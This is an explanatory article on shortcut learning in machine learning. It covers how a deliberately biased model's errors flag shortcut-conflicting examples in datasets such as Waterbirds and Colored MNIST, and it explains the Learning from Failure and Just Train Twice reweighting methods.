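# Using deliberately biased models to find shortcut-aligned and shortcut-conflicting examples

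## What are shortcut-aligned and shortcut-conflicting examples, and why are they hard to find?

A shortcut, also called a spurious feature or bias attribute, is a feature that predicts the labels in a dataset (the correct answers attached to the examples) but isn't what the task is meant to test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognises cars in photographs. If most of the cars are on a highway, the highway predicts the label nearly as well as the car does, and ordinary training doesn't push the program to rely on the car instead. The program can then score well on its training photographs and on new ones from the same collection, but fail on a car in a field.

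In most datasets of this kind, the shortcut fails for some examples, such as a car in a garage or a highway with no car on it. Those examples show whether a model has learned the task, but usually nobody has recorded which ones they are. One way to find them is to deliberately train a model that learns little besides the shortcut, then look at which examples it gets wrong.

### Waterbirds

The standard illustration is an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The background is either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the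 training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear against the matching background, so a model can use the background as a shortcut for telling the two types apart.

The rule "water behind the bird means waterbird, land means landbird" labels 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly and 240 wrongly. The 4,555 are shortcut-aligned examples and the 240 are shortcut-conflicting examples. Most papers call them "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines these terms using an unintended rule like this one. An example is aligned if the rule classifies it correctly and conflicting if it does not. The paper also requires that the label be almost certain once the shortcut is known, meaning that the conditional entropy H(label | shortcut) is close to zero. Waterbirds meets this condition only roughly. The group sizes imply that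 the entropy of the bird type is 0.78 bits by itself and 0.24 bits once the background is known.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, whose training sizes appear in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023):

| Group | Training images | Share | Under the background rule |
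|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | aligned |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | aligned |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | conflicting |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | conflicting |

Some papers mistakenly swap the two types of bird when reporting these shares. In *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), waterbirds on water appear as the largest group, and the table of group counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) contains the same swap. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

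Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to make its average loss over all training examples as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Conflicting images make up only 5% of Waterbirds, so a model that used only the background would still score about 95% on any test with the same proportions, even though it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

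For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on Waterbirds in the standard way, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would get 50%. To measure accuracy on the rare groups, they had to build the test set differently from the training set, splitting each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, and then weight the average back to the training proportions. They could do this only because they controlled how the images were made.

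### The other datasets

Four more datasets recur in this literature.

The CelebA training set contains 162,770 celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, standard training gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on the group with the lowest accuracy.

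MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use negation when they wanted a contradiction, so the shortcut is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have one of these words in a second sentence that follows from the first, which makes them the smallest group.

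CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race, so a harmless comment that mentions Muslims is a typical conflicting example. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) points out that the dataset has two versions, one that merges all the identities into a single yes-or-no feature and one that keeps them separate.

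Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour usually predicts the digit. Researchers can choose the share of aligned images, and Nam and colleagues use 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%. On a test set where colour was unrelated to the digit, a standard model's accuracy fell from 77.6% when 95% of the training images were aligned to 35.3% when 99.5% were.

The split into aligned and conflicting examples is clearest in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, where researchers added the shortcut by hand. It is less clear in CelebA, where the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of training images, because the largest group is non-blond women, with 71,629 images. Always answering "not blond" would be right for 85%. The rule holds only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) counts both blond men and non-blond women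 as minority groups, but a model would have little reason to learn the rule that non-blond women conflict with.

CivilComments has a similar difficulty. According to the group counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, about 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against about 8% of the rest, so a mention raises the odds of toxicity, but most such comments are still not toxic. In MultiNLI, the absence of a negation word does not point to any one of the three labels. Liu and colleagues do not split either dataset into aligned and conflicting examples. On such data it is safer to refer to particular groups, usually the one with the lowest accuracy, and to check which rule is meant when examples are called "conflicting".

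### Why nobody has the labels

Group labels record which group each example belongs to. Waterbirds comes with them because its makers chose every background. For most data, someone would have to label the examples one at a time, and the work grows with the number of possible shortcuts. Liu and colleagues note that in CivilComments, an annotator has to mark every identity that a comment mentions. Nam and colleagues add that annotators need to understand the shortcut clearly before they can label it.

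Human annotations are not always reliable either. Pezeshki and colleagues point to annotators' biases and limited precision. Even Waterbirds, a small, artificial dataset, has some wrong bird labels and some backgrounds that show both land and water. Hill and colleagues leave the wrong labels uncorrected so that their results stay comparable with earlier work.

More money would solve most of this, but researchers can only ask annotators to mark the background once someone suspects that models use it as a shortcut. Confirming such a suspicion can also take a lot of work. Nam and colleagues give the example of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, which relied more on texture than on shape. To show this, researchers had to generate artificial images that put the texture of one thing on the shape of another.

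In other cases, people discover the shortcut only after a model fails. Pezeshki and colleagues mention programs for reading chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic that relied on features such as the patient's age or position. The programs looked accurate until doctors tried them in new hospitals. Developers would probably not have thought to annotate position beforehand, and Pezeshki and colleagues write that some misleading patterns may be "alien or invisible to humans". They also argue that different models rely on different shortcuts. If so, group labels that suit one model may miss the patterns that mislead another.

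A cheaper compromise is to annotate only a small validation set, which is kept out of training and used to choose settings. Liu and colleagues do this with validation sets between two and ten times smaller than the training sets. They acknowledge that this does not solve the second difficulty, since whoever defines the groups must already know about the shortcut.

### Reading the mistakes of a poor model

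The alternative is to use a model to sort the examples. Researchers train an auxiliary model that is limited in some way, such as being small, stopping training early, or seeing only part of each input, in the hope that it learns the easy pattern and not the harder one that the task is about. In Waterbirds, it would learn backgrounds instead of birds, and would therefore misclassify landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. This requires no background annotations, because the class labels are enough to identify the mistakes. The auxiliary model is called a biased model, and the training examples it misclassifies form its error set. Often researchers then train another model, the main model, with extra weight on the error set, and hope that it will rely less on the shortcut. The biased model has to be limited because a large network trained to the end fits its training data almost perfectly.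 In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, even the worst group reached at least 99.9% training accuracy, which leaves hardly any errors to use.

Membership of the error set is thus a flag that says "this example probably conflicts with a shortcut". Three numbers describe how good the flags are. Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that really are conflicting, and recall is the fraction of all conflicting examples that received a flag. Enrichment compares the error set with the data it came from:

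enrichment = (share of conflicting examples in the error set) ÷ (share of conflicting examples in the training set)

Enrichment is precision divided by the overall rate of conflicting examples. A value of 1 means the flags are no better than picking examples at random.

Suppose a biased model misclassifies 400 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, and 200 of those 400 are conflicting. The precision is 50%, and the recall is 83% because the training set contains 240 conflicting images. Conflicting images make up 5% of the training set and 50% of the error set, so the enrichment is about 10. A random sample of 400 training images would contain only about 20 conflicting ones.

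None of the three numbers is enough by itself. If a biased model made only one mistake, on a waterbird in a forest, its precision would be 100% and its enrichment would be 20, the highest possible for conflicting images in this dataset, but its recall would be under half a percent. Flagging every image would raise recall to 100% but lower enrichment to 1. The maximum enrichment also depends on the share of examples that conflict. It is 20 when 5% conflict and 200 when 0.5% do, as in the hardest version of Colored MNIST, so an enrichment of 15 is strong in the first case and weak in the second.

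Liu and colleagues report precision and recall for only the worst group, not for all conflicting examples. In Waterbirds, that group is the 56 waterbirds on land. If a biased model always followed the background, its error set would be exactly the 240 conflicting images. Its precision for waterbirds on land would be only 23% (56 out of 240), because the 184 landbirds on water would count as false alarms. A model can therefore have low worst-group precision even when it detects conflicting examples very well.

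All of these measures require group labels, so researchers can compute them only where someone already knows the shortcut and has annotated it. This is why they keep using the same few datasets. When nobody has noticed the shortcut, researchers have to judge the flags another way, such as by looking for something the flagged examples have in common.

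## Why do a weak model's mistakes point to shortcut-conflicting examples?

A biased model's mistakes identify shortcut-conflicting examples only if the model learns the shortcut before the intended feature, which does not happen with every shortcut. Nam and colleagues studied when it happens by taking datasets in which every image has two attributes and swapping which attribute was the intended feature and which was the shortcut.

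### Malignant and benign shortcuts

Nam and colleagues trained one classifier to name the digit in Colored MNIST images, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. The shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of the training images. For comparison, they trained classifiers for the same two tasks on images where digit and colour were unrelated. They tested all the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of every digit in every colour, where the shortcut doesn't help. They then repeated the experiment with Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has one type of artificial damage, and the dataset comes in two versions with different types of damage.

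| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Test accuracy, shortcut in training data | Test accuracy, no shortcut in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | object | damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | damage | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | object | damage | 21.07% | 79.65% |
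| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | damage | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

The same correlation between colour and digit badly hurts a classifier trained to recognise digits but hardly affects one trained to recognise colour. On the CIFAR images, the object classifiers scored not far above the 10% that a rule using only the damage would score, while the damage classifiers lost little more than one percentage point.

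Nam and colleagues call a shortcut malignant if a model trained on the data does worse on the balanced test set than a model trained on data without the shortcut, and benign if it does not. They propose that a shortcut is malignant when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. They do not measure ease directly, so there is some risk of circularity, because colour counts as easier than digits on the grounds that models learn it instead. The last column of the table gives some independent support, since without any shortcut the classifiers learned colour and damage almost perfectly, and digits and objects less well.

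A biased model can therefore expose only malignant shortcuts. If the task is to name the colour and the digit predicts the colour in 99% of the images, the model does not need that correlation to do the task, so its errors will not reveal it.

### The loss on conflicting examples rises before it falls

Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples. With a malignant shortcut, the loss on aligned examples dropped quickly to zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only when the aligned loss was nearly zero. With a benign shortcut, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

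A rising loss on shortcut-conflicting examples means the model is doing worse on them than it did before training. An untrained digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, which is a loss of about 2.3 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.1). Suppose most red digits are zeros. Once the classifier learns this, it may give a red seven only a 1% chance of being a seven, which doubles the loss on that image to 4.6.

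The gap between the curves is largest early in training, so the model's errors should contain the highest proportion of conflicting examples then. This is why Nam and colleagues' algorithm, Learning from Failure, amplifies the model's early predictions. They also see a parallel with an earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn the common patterns in correctly labelled examples before the random patterns in wrongly labelled ones. This parallel suggests a problem for the method, because wrongly labelled examples would also have a high loss early in training, whether or not they conflict with a shortcut.

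In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show more directly which feature a network learns first. They trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) recorded its output for full images, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The output for backgrounds settled much sooner than the output for birds. These measurements cover only landbirds on land, the largest aligned group, so they don't show what happens to conflicting images.

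### Simplicity bias

The cause is usually called simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions before complex ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews several versions of this finding. Rahaman and colleagues showed that networks learn smooth, low-frequency functions before more rapidly varying ones. Jo and Bengio found that image networks depend so heavily on surface statistics that filtering the training images badly damaged test performance. Many researchers consider this tendency useful because simple rules often generalise well, but Shah and colleagues argued that it also causes over-reliance on spurious correlations.

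According to the same 2022 paper, simplicity bias can produce gaps between groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model than another. A cluster of errors in one group is therefore not proof of a shortcut, since the group may just be harder.

### What the theory shows

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out the early stage of training mathematically for a two-layer network. In their set-up, each input is the sum of an intended feature, a shortcut feature and random noise. For the first steps the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily, at a rate proportional to:

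intended feature: (strength of the feature)² × (number of examples in the class)

shortcut: (strength of the shortcut)² × (number of examples in the class with the shortcut − number of examples in the other class with it)

In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds have a water background, a difference of 873, and there are 1,113 waterbirds in all. The water contributes more than the bird only if its squared strength is at least 1.27 times the bird's. Nobody knows these strengths for real photographs, but the shortcut's count (here 873) can never exceed the intended feature's count (here 1,113). A shortcut that is no stronger than the intended feature therefore cannot contribute more, however well it predicts the label. This agrees with the benign cases in the table above.

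A strong enough shortcut pushes the model's output towards an example's label if the example is aligned and away from it if the example is conflicting. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the aligned groups are also sufficiently larger than the conflicting groups, the output separates nearly all aligned examples from nearly all conflicting ones with high probability.

Their second result concerns a slightly later point, when the linear approximation has converged. It depends on the noise-to-signal ratio of each feature, which is how much the feature varies divided by its strength. This gives "easier to learn" a definition that does not depend on the outcome. With balanced classes and few conflicting examples, the contribution of the intended feature to the output on aligned examples is at most about

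√2 × (noise-to-signal ratio of the shortcut) ÷ (noise-to-signal ratio of the intended feature)

apart from terms that shrink as the data grow. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the intended feature's, the limit is about 0.14, on a scale where the labels are +1 and −1. In an experiment on Colored MNIST, the output of a small image network depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch.

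Using the shortcut alone brings the model's loss on aligned examples close to zero, so they stop pushing it towards the intended feature. Later the model also overfits the few conflicting examples, as Yang and colleagues note, so its errors are useful for detection only early in training.

Fazla and Hashemi analyse the loss on individual examples. They use the margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so that it is positive when the prediction is right. Write r for the share of aligned examples, and let I and S be the strengths of the intended feature and the shortcut. (Strength here is already on the scale that sets the speed of learning, so nothing is squared.) At the start of training the expected margin is zero, and it changes at the speed

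aligned examples: ½ [I + S(2r − 1)]

conflicting examples: ½ [I − S(2r − 1)]

A margin of zero corresponds to a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). If S(2r − 1) is greater than I, the margin of conflicting examples turns negative and their loss rises above 0.69, while the loss on aligned examples falls below it. This reproduces the divergence that Nam and colleagues saw in their loss curves. For this to happen, the shortcut has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature when 95% of the examples are aligned, and more than five times as strong when 60% are.

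In a more realistic version, the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature vary from example to example. The loss on a conflicting example then rises only if its shortcut is strong enough relative to its intended feature, and the threshold depends on totals over the whole dataset. For example, the model might learn a waterbird that fills the frame in front of a faint strip of forest early, so that the image never enters the error set. Even under ideal conditions, then, we should expect the error set to miss conflicting examples whose shortcut is weak or whose intended feature is unusually clear.

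Both analyses simplify a great deal. Fazla and Hashemi assume an infinitely wide network with separate weights for the intended feature and the shortcut, which no ordinary image classifier has. They confirm the condition on synthetic data built to satisfy the same assumptions. The theory gives a mechanism, but the evidence that real networks follow it comes mainly from the loss curves and the Waterbirds measurements.

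Their experiments on selecting training data provide some indirect evidence. They ranked examples by EL2N, a difficulty score that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label, and trained a standard model on 10% of the data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.13% with the highest-scoring examples, 39.88% with the lowest-scoring and 62.15% with a random selection. On Colored MNIST, the corresponding figures were 52.67%, 0.00% and 1.82%. We would expect these results if the hard examples included most of the conflicting ones. But on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut, the highest-scoring examples gave 35.19%, worse than the lowest-scoring (53.47%) and a random selection (65.97%). We can't tell from the trained model's accuracy whether the score failed to select conflicting examples there or selected something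 else as well.

### What the error set should contain

Given how closely a biased model follows the shortcut, it is possible to calculate what its errors should look like. Let r again be the share of aligned examples, and let e be the probability that the model departs from the shortcut on any given example. With two classes:

- An aligned example is an error when the model departs from the shortcut. These errors make up r × e of the dataset.
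- A conflicting example is an error when the model follows the shortcut. These errors make up (1 − r)(1 − e) of the dataset.

The share of conflicting examples in the error set, which is the precision of the flags, is therefore

(1 − r)(1 − e) ÷ [(1 − r)(1 − e) + r e]

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* as a theorem on "minority enrichment", writing ρ for r and ε for e. In their Waterbirds example, r = 0.95 and e = 0.02, so conflicting examples make up about 72% of the weak model's mistakes, 14 times their share of the training set.

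The table shows how the result changes with r and e.

| Aligned share r | e = 0.01 | e = 0.02 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 84% | 72% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.995 | 33% | 20% | 9% | 4% |

On Waterbirds, a model that follows the background 95% of the time should misclassify about 228 of the 240 conflicting images and about 228 of the 4,555 aligned ones. If every misclassified image is flagged as conflicting, about half of the flags will be wrong. If only 1% of the images conflicted with the shortcut, about five in six flags would be wrong.

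Most flags are correct only when e is smaller than 1 − r, that is, when the model departs from the shortcut less often than the shortcut fails. For 90% precision, e must be below about 0.6% when 5% of the examples conflict, and below about 0.1% when 1% do. The biased model therefore has to follow the shortcut very closely when conflicts are rare, which is also when people are least likely to find them by looking through the data.

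Recall is 1 − e whatever the value of r, so the model with e = 0.05 catches 95% of the conflicting examples in every row of the table. Enrichment rises as conflicting examples become rarer, from 10 at r = 0.95 to about 17 at r = 0.995, with an upper limit of (1 − e) ÷ e, which is 19 here. When a paper reports high enrichment on a dataset with very few conflicting examples, the error set may still be mostly false alarms.

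The results of Garg and colleagues show how the rarity of conflicting examples affects real classifiers. Their method splits each class into an "easy" branch, for training examples that a model gets right, and a "hard" branch, for those it misclassifies, and then trains the classifier to predict both class and branch. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, 98.7% of the aligned test images went to the easy branch of their class and 83.7% of the conflicting ones to the hard branch. The sorting was less accurate on Waterbirds, where 89% to 93% of the aligned images went to the easy branch and 74% to 82% of the conflicting ones to the hard branch. If the training images were sorted at these rates, however, conflicting images would make up about a quarter of the hard branches in Colored MNIST and about a third in Waterbirds. The share is lower in Colored MNIST, despite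 the more accurate sorting, because only about 260 of its roughly 54,000 training images are conflicting.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula uses a single e for aligned and conflicting examples, and this is probably its least realistic feature. A model that has partly learned the digits departs from colour mainly where digit and colour disagree. In the Colored MNIST experiment with 99% aligned images, the ordinary digit classifier of Nam and colleagues was right on 44.83% of the conflicting test images. Since its accuracy on the whole test set was 50.34%, and a tenth of that set is aligned, it must have been right on nearly all the aligned images. If training images behaved in the same way, its errors would include hardly any false alarms but would miss almost half of the conflicting examples. With separate rates, e₁ for errors on aligned examples and e₂ for correct predictions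 on conflicting ones, the formula becomes

(1 − r)(1 − e₂) ÷ [(1 − r)(1 − e₂) + r e₁]

More training tends to lower e₁ and raise e₂, so stopping later should give fewer false alarms and more misses.

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in every class. Garg and colleagues warn that with severe class imbalance, even a small error rate in a very large class can produce more errors than there are real conflicting examples. The milder imbalance in Waterbirds can also produce many false alarms. A model that over-predicts "landbird", the label of 77% of the training images, might misclassify 20% of the waterbirds on water. That would be 211 false alarms, nearly four times the number of waterbirds on land.

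Garg and colleagues adapt the formula to such cases by using the aligned share within each class. In CelebA, women are the aligned group in the blond class and make up 94% of it, while men are the aligned group in the non-blond class and make up only 48%. The hard branches identified 73.3% of the blond men but only 28.7% of the non-blond women.

The argument also assumes that the labels are correct and that there is only one shortcut. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random and 1% of the examples conflict, a model that follows the shortcut perfectly will flag about as many mislabelled aligned examples as conflicting ones. Fazla and Hashemi show that when there are several shortcuts, the loss on an example rises early only if the shortcuts it conflicts with outweigh the intended feature and the shortcuts it agrees with combined. An image that conflicts with one shortcut but agrees with another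 may therefore look easy from the start.

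## How do learning from failure and just train twice work?

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both use a biased model's errors to weight the training examples for the main model. Learning from Failure (2020) trains the two models side by side and updates the example weights at every step. Just Train Twice (2021) trains the biased model first, makes a fixed list of the examples it gets wrong, and then trains the main model on data in which those examples appear many times.

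### Learning from Failure, step by step

Nam and colleagues repeat four steps until training ends:

1. Draw a batch of training examples at random (256 at a time in their experiments).
2. Update the biased model on the batch, using a loss that favours the examples it already gets right.
3. Compute a weight for each example by comparing the biased model's loss with the main model's loss.
4. Update the main model on the same batch, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

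The weights play no part in the biased model's updates, so nothing the main model learns can change it.

The loss in step 2 is generalised cross-entropy. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −ln p. Generalised cross-entropy is

(1 − p^q) ÷ q

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers choose in advance. As q approaches 0 the formula turns into −ln p, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed this loss in 2018 for training on data with wrong labels, where a model does better if it leaves some examples unfitted. Nam and colleagues use it so that the biased model leaves the conflicting examples unfitted.

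The two losses differ in their gradients, which are the direction and size of the change that an example makes to the model's parameters. The derivative of −ln p is −1/p, and the derivative of generalised cross-entropy is −p^(q−1), so generalised cross-entropy multiplies each example's ordinary cross-entropy gradient by p^q. The table gives this factor for q = 0.7, which Nam and colleagues took from Zhang and Sabuncu without tuning it.

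| Probability of the correct label (p) | Share of gradient kept | Pull with ordinary cross-entropy | Pull with generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.99 | 0.04 |

An example's "pull" is the size of the gradient on the model's raw score for the correct label, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. With ordinary cross-entropy, the pull equals 1 − p, so an example at p = 0.1 has nine times the pull of one at p = 0.9. With generalised cross-entropy, the example at p = 0.1 has only about twice the pull of the one at p = 0.9, and an example at p = 0.01 has less than half.

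As a result, the bias reinforces itself. Once the classifier picks up the colour, the red seven's probability drops from about 0.1 to 0.01. With ordinary cross-entropy, the image's pull would now be close to its maximum, and the model would eventually learn to treat it as an exception. With generalised cross-entropy, the pull falls from 0.18 to 0.04, so the image has hardly any further effect.

Nam and colleagues' training curves fit this account. An ordinary network and the biased one both reached 100% accuracy on aligned examples. On conflicting examples, the ordinary network reached about 50%, while the biased network stayed close to random guessing.

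### The relative-difficulty weight

In step 3, the weight of an example is

W = (biased model's loss) ÷ (biased model's loss + main model's loss)

with ordinary cross-entropy for both losses. Nam and colleagues call W the relative difficulty of the example. It is close to 1 when the biased model does much worse than the main model, and close to 0 when it does much better. At the very start neither model knows anything, so the losses are about equal and every example has a weight of about 0.5.

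Here are four made-up cases:

| Example | Biased model's p | Main model's p | Biased model's loss | Main model's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, early in training | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Conflicting, early in training | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Aligned, later | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Conflicting, later | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

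If 99% of the training images are aligned, a batch of 256 contains about 253 aligned images and three conflicting ones. With the early weights, the three conflicting images carry about 7% of the batch's total weight, compared with 1% if all images counted equally. With the later weights, they carry more than half. The main model's weighted training data therefore becomes more balanced as the biased model relies more confidently on the shortcut.

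An example's losses can vary a lot from one epoch to the next, so Nam and colleagues compute its weight from a moving average of each loss. Each update adds 70% of the old average to 30% of the new loss.

"Learning from Failure" also tests how much the method depends on the biased model's loss. On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, accuracy on the balanced test set was 50.34% with standard training and 74.01% with the full method. Training the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy, with everything else unchanged, gave 49.90%, which eliminated the gain. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a little of the gain remained. Accuracy was 22.72% with standard training, 25.15% with ordinary cross-entropy for the biased model, and 41.37% with the full method. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary network partly learns the intended feature along with the shortcut, so it is a poor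 guide to which examples conflict with the shortcut.

In another test, Nam and colleagues kept the biased model but replaced the weight with a rule from RUBi, an earlier method that uses the biased model's output to mask the main model's predictions. Accuracy on the same Colored MNIST data was 52.41%. They conclude that reweighting examples generally works better than changing predictions, although this comparison covers only one dataset.

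### Results in the 2020 paper

Nam and colleagues compared Learning from Failure with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Aligned share | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
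|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
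| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

The figures are accuracies on the balanced test set. Group DRO uses group labels and scores lower than a method without them, but it is designed to improve performance on the worst group, and the table reports an average over all groups.

On CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, learning from failure raised accuracy on conflicting test images from 52.52% with standard training to 81.24%, compared with 83.40% for Group DRO. With heavy makeup as the label, accuracy rose from 33.75% to 45.48%, compared with 50.24% for Group DRO.

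Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition, with photographs of six actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. Crowd workers sorted the images by setting. Photographs in the typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, went into the training set (1,941 images), and the others went into the test set (654 images). Standard training reached 51.85% test accuracy and Learning from Failure reached 62.98%. The biased model's ability to detect conflicting images probably doesn't explain this gain, because the training set should contain almost none. Nam and colleagues attribute it to extra training on relatively hard images.

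### Just Train Twice, step by step

Liu and colleagues wanted a simpler method, with no special loss and no second model running alongside the main one. Their procedure is:

1. Train a model in the standard way for T epochs.
2. List every training example that this model misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a larger training set that contains each listed example λ times and every other example once.
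4. Train the main model on the larger set in the standard way.

Stopping training early helps keep the first model biased. On the image datasets, so does strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that makes it harder for a network to memorise individual examples. If λ is 1, step 4 is standard training on the original data.

Liu and colleagues started from networks that already had general training, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and chose T and λ by the main model's worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The chosen values differ a lot between datasets:

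| Dataset | T (epochs) | λ (copies of each listed example) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 |

Waterbirds needs more epochs because CelebA's training set is about 34 times as large.

The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report for waterbirds on land imply that the Waterbirds error set has about 257 images, 49 of them waterbirds on land. Including each of these images 100 times gives 25,700 images, and the other 4,538 images appear once. The main model therefore trains on about 30,200 images per epoch, 85% of them copies from the error set. Waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training images to about 16%.

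Just Train Twice either puts an example on its list or leaves it off, so it can treat two similar examples very differently. Suppose there are two classes, and the biased model gives one image a 49% chance of its correct label and another image 51%. On Waterbirds, the main model in Just Train Twice would train on the first image 100 times per epoch and the second once. In Learning from Failure, if the main model gives both images a probability of 0.7 for their correct labels, their weights are 0.67 and 0.65. However, the list is easier to inspect than Learning from Failure's weights, which keep changing for every image during training.

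### Does the list have to stay fixed?

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tested updating the error set while the main model trained. They built the initial set as usual, from the errors of a first model trained for 50 epochs, then replaced it at regular intervals with the main model's current errors. They re-tuned all the settings for each interval length.

| List replaced every | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
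|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| never (the standard method) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Replacing the list every 10 or 20 epochs instead of every 50 clearly hurts, lowering worst-group accuracy from 88.6% to between 72% and 77%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed list "appears to be critical", at least on Waterbirds. The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, because replacing the list every 30 or 50 epochs did as well as never replacing it. The list seems to need to last long enough for the main model to learn from it.

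Liu and colleagues do not establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that the main model soon classifies the listed images correctly when each counts 100 times. If the list then changes to the main model's current errors, those images drop out and lose their extra weight, and the main model can start relying on the shortcut again.

An older method, CVaR DRO (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk), also concentrates on examples that the model finds hard and needs no group labels. It trains a single model, using at each step only the fraction α of examples with the highest loss at that moment. Liu and colleagues checked which examples it picked during training. On Waterbirds, its selection at some points included as little as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while the Just Train Twice list held nearly 90% of them throughout. On CelebA, the best value of α was 0.85%, the same as the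 share of blond men in the training set. The selection was slightly more precise than the Just Train Twice list but so small that it covered only 13% of the blond men, against nearly 95% for the list. On MultiNLI, CVaR DRO gave less and less weight to the group with the lowest accuracy as training went on.

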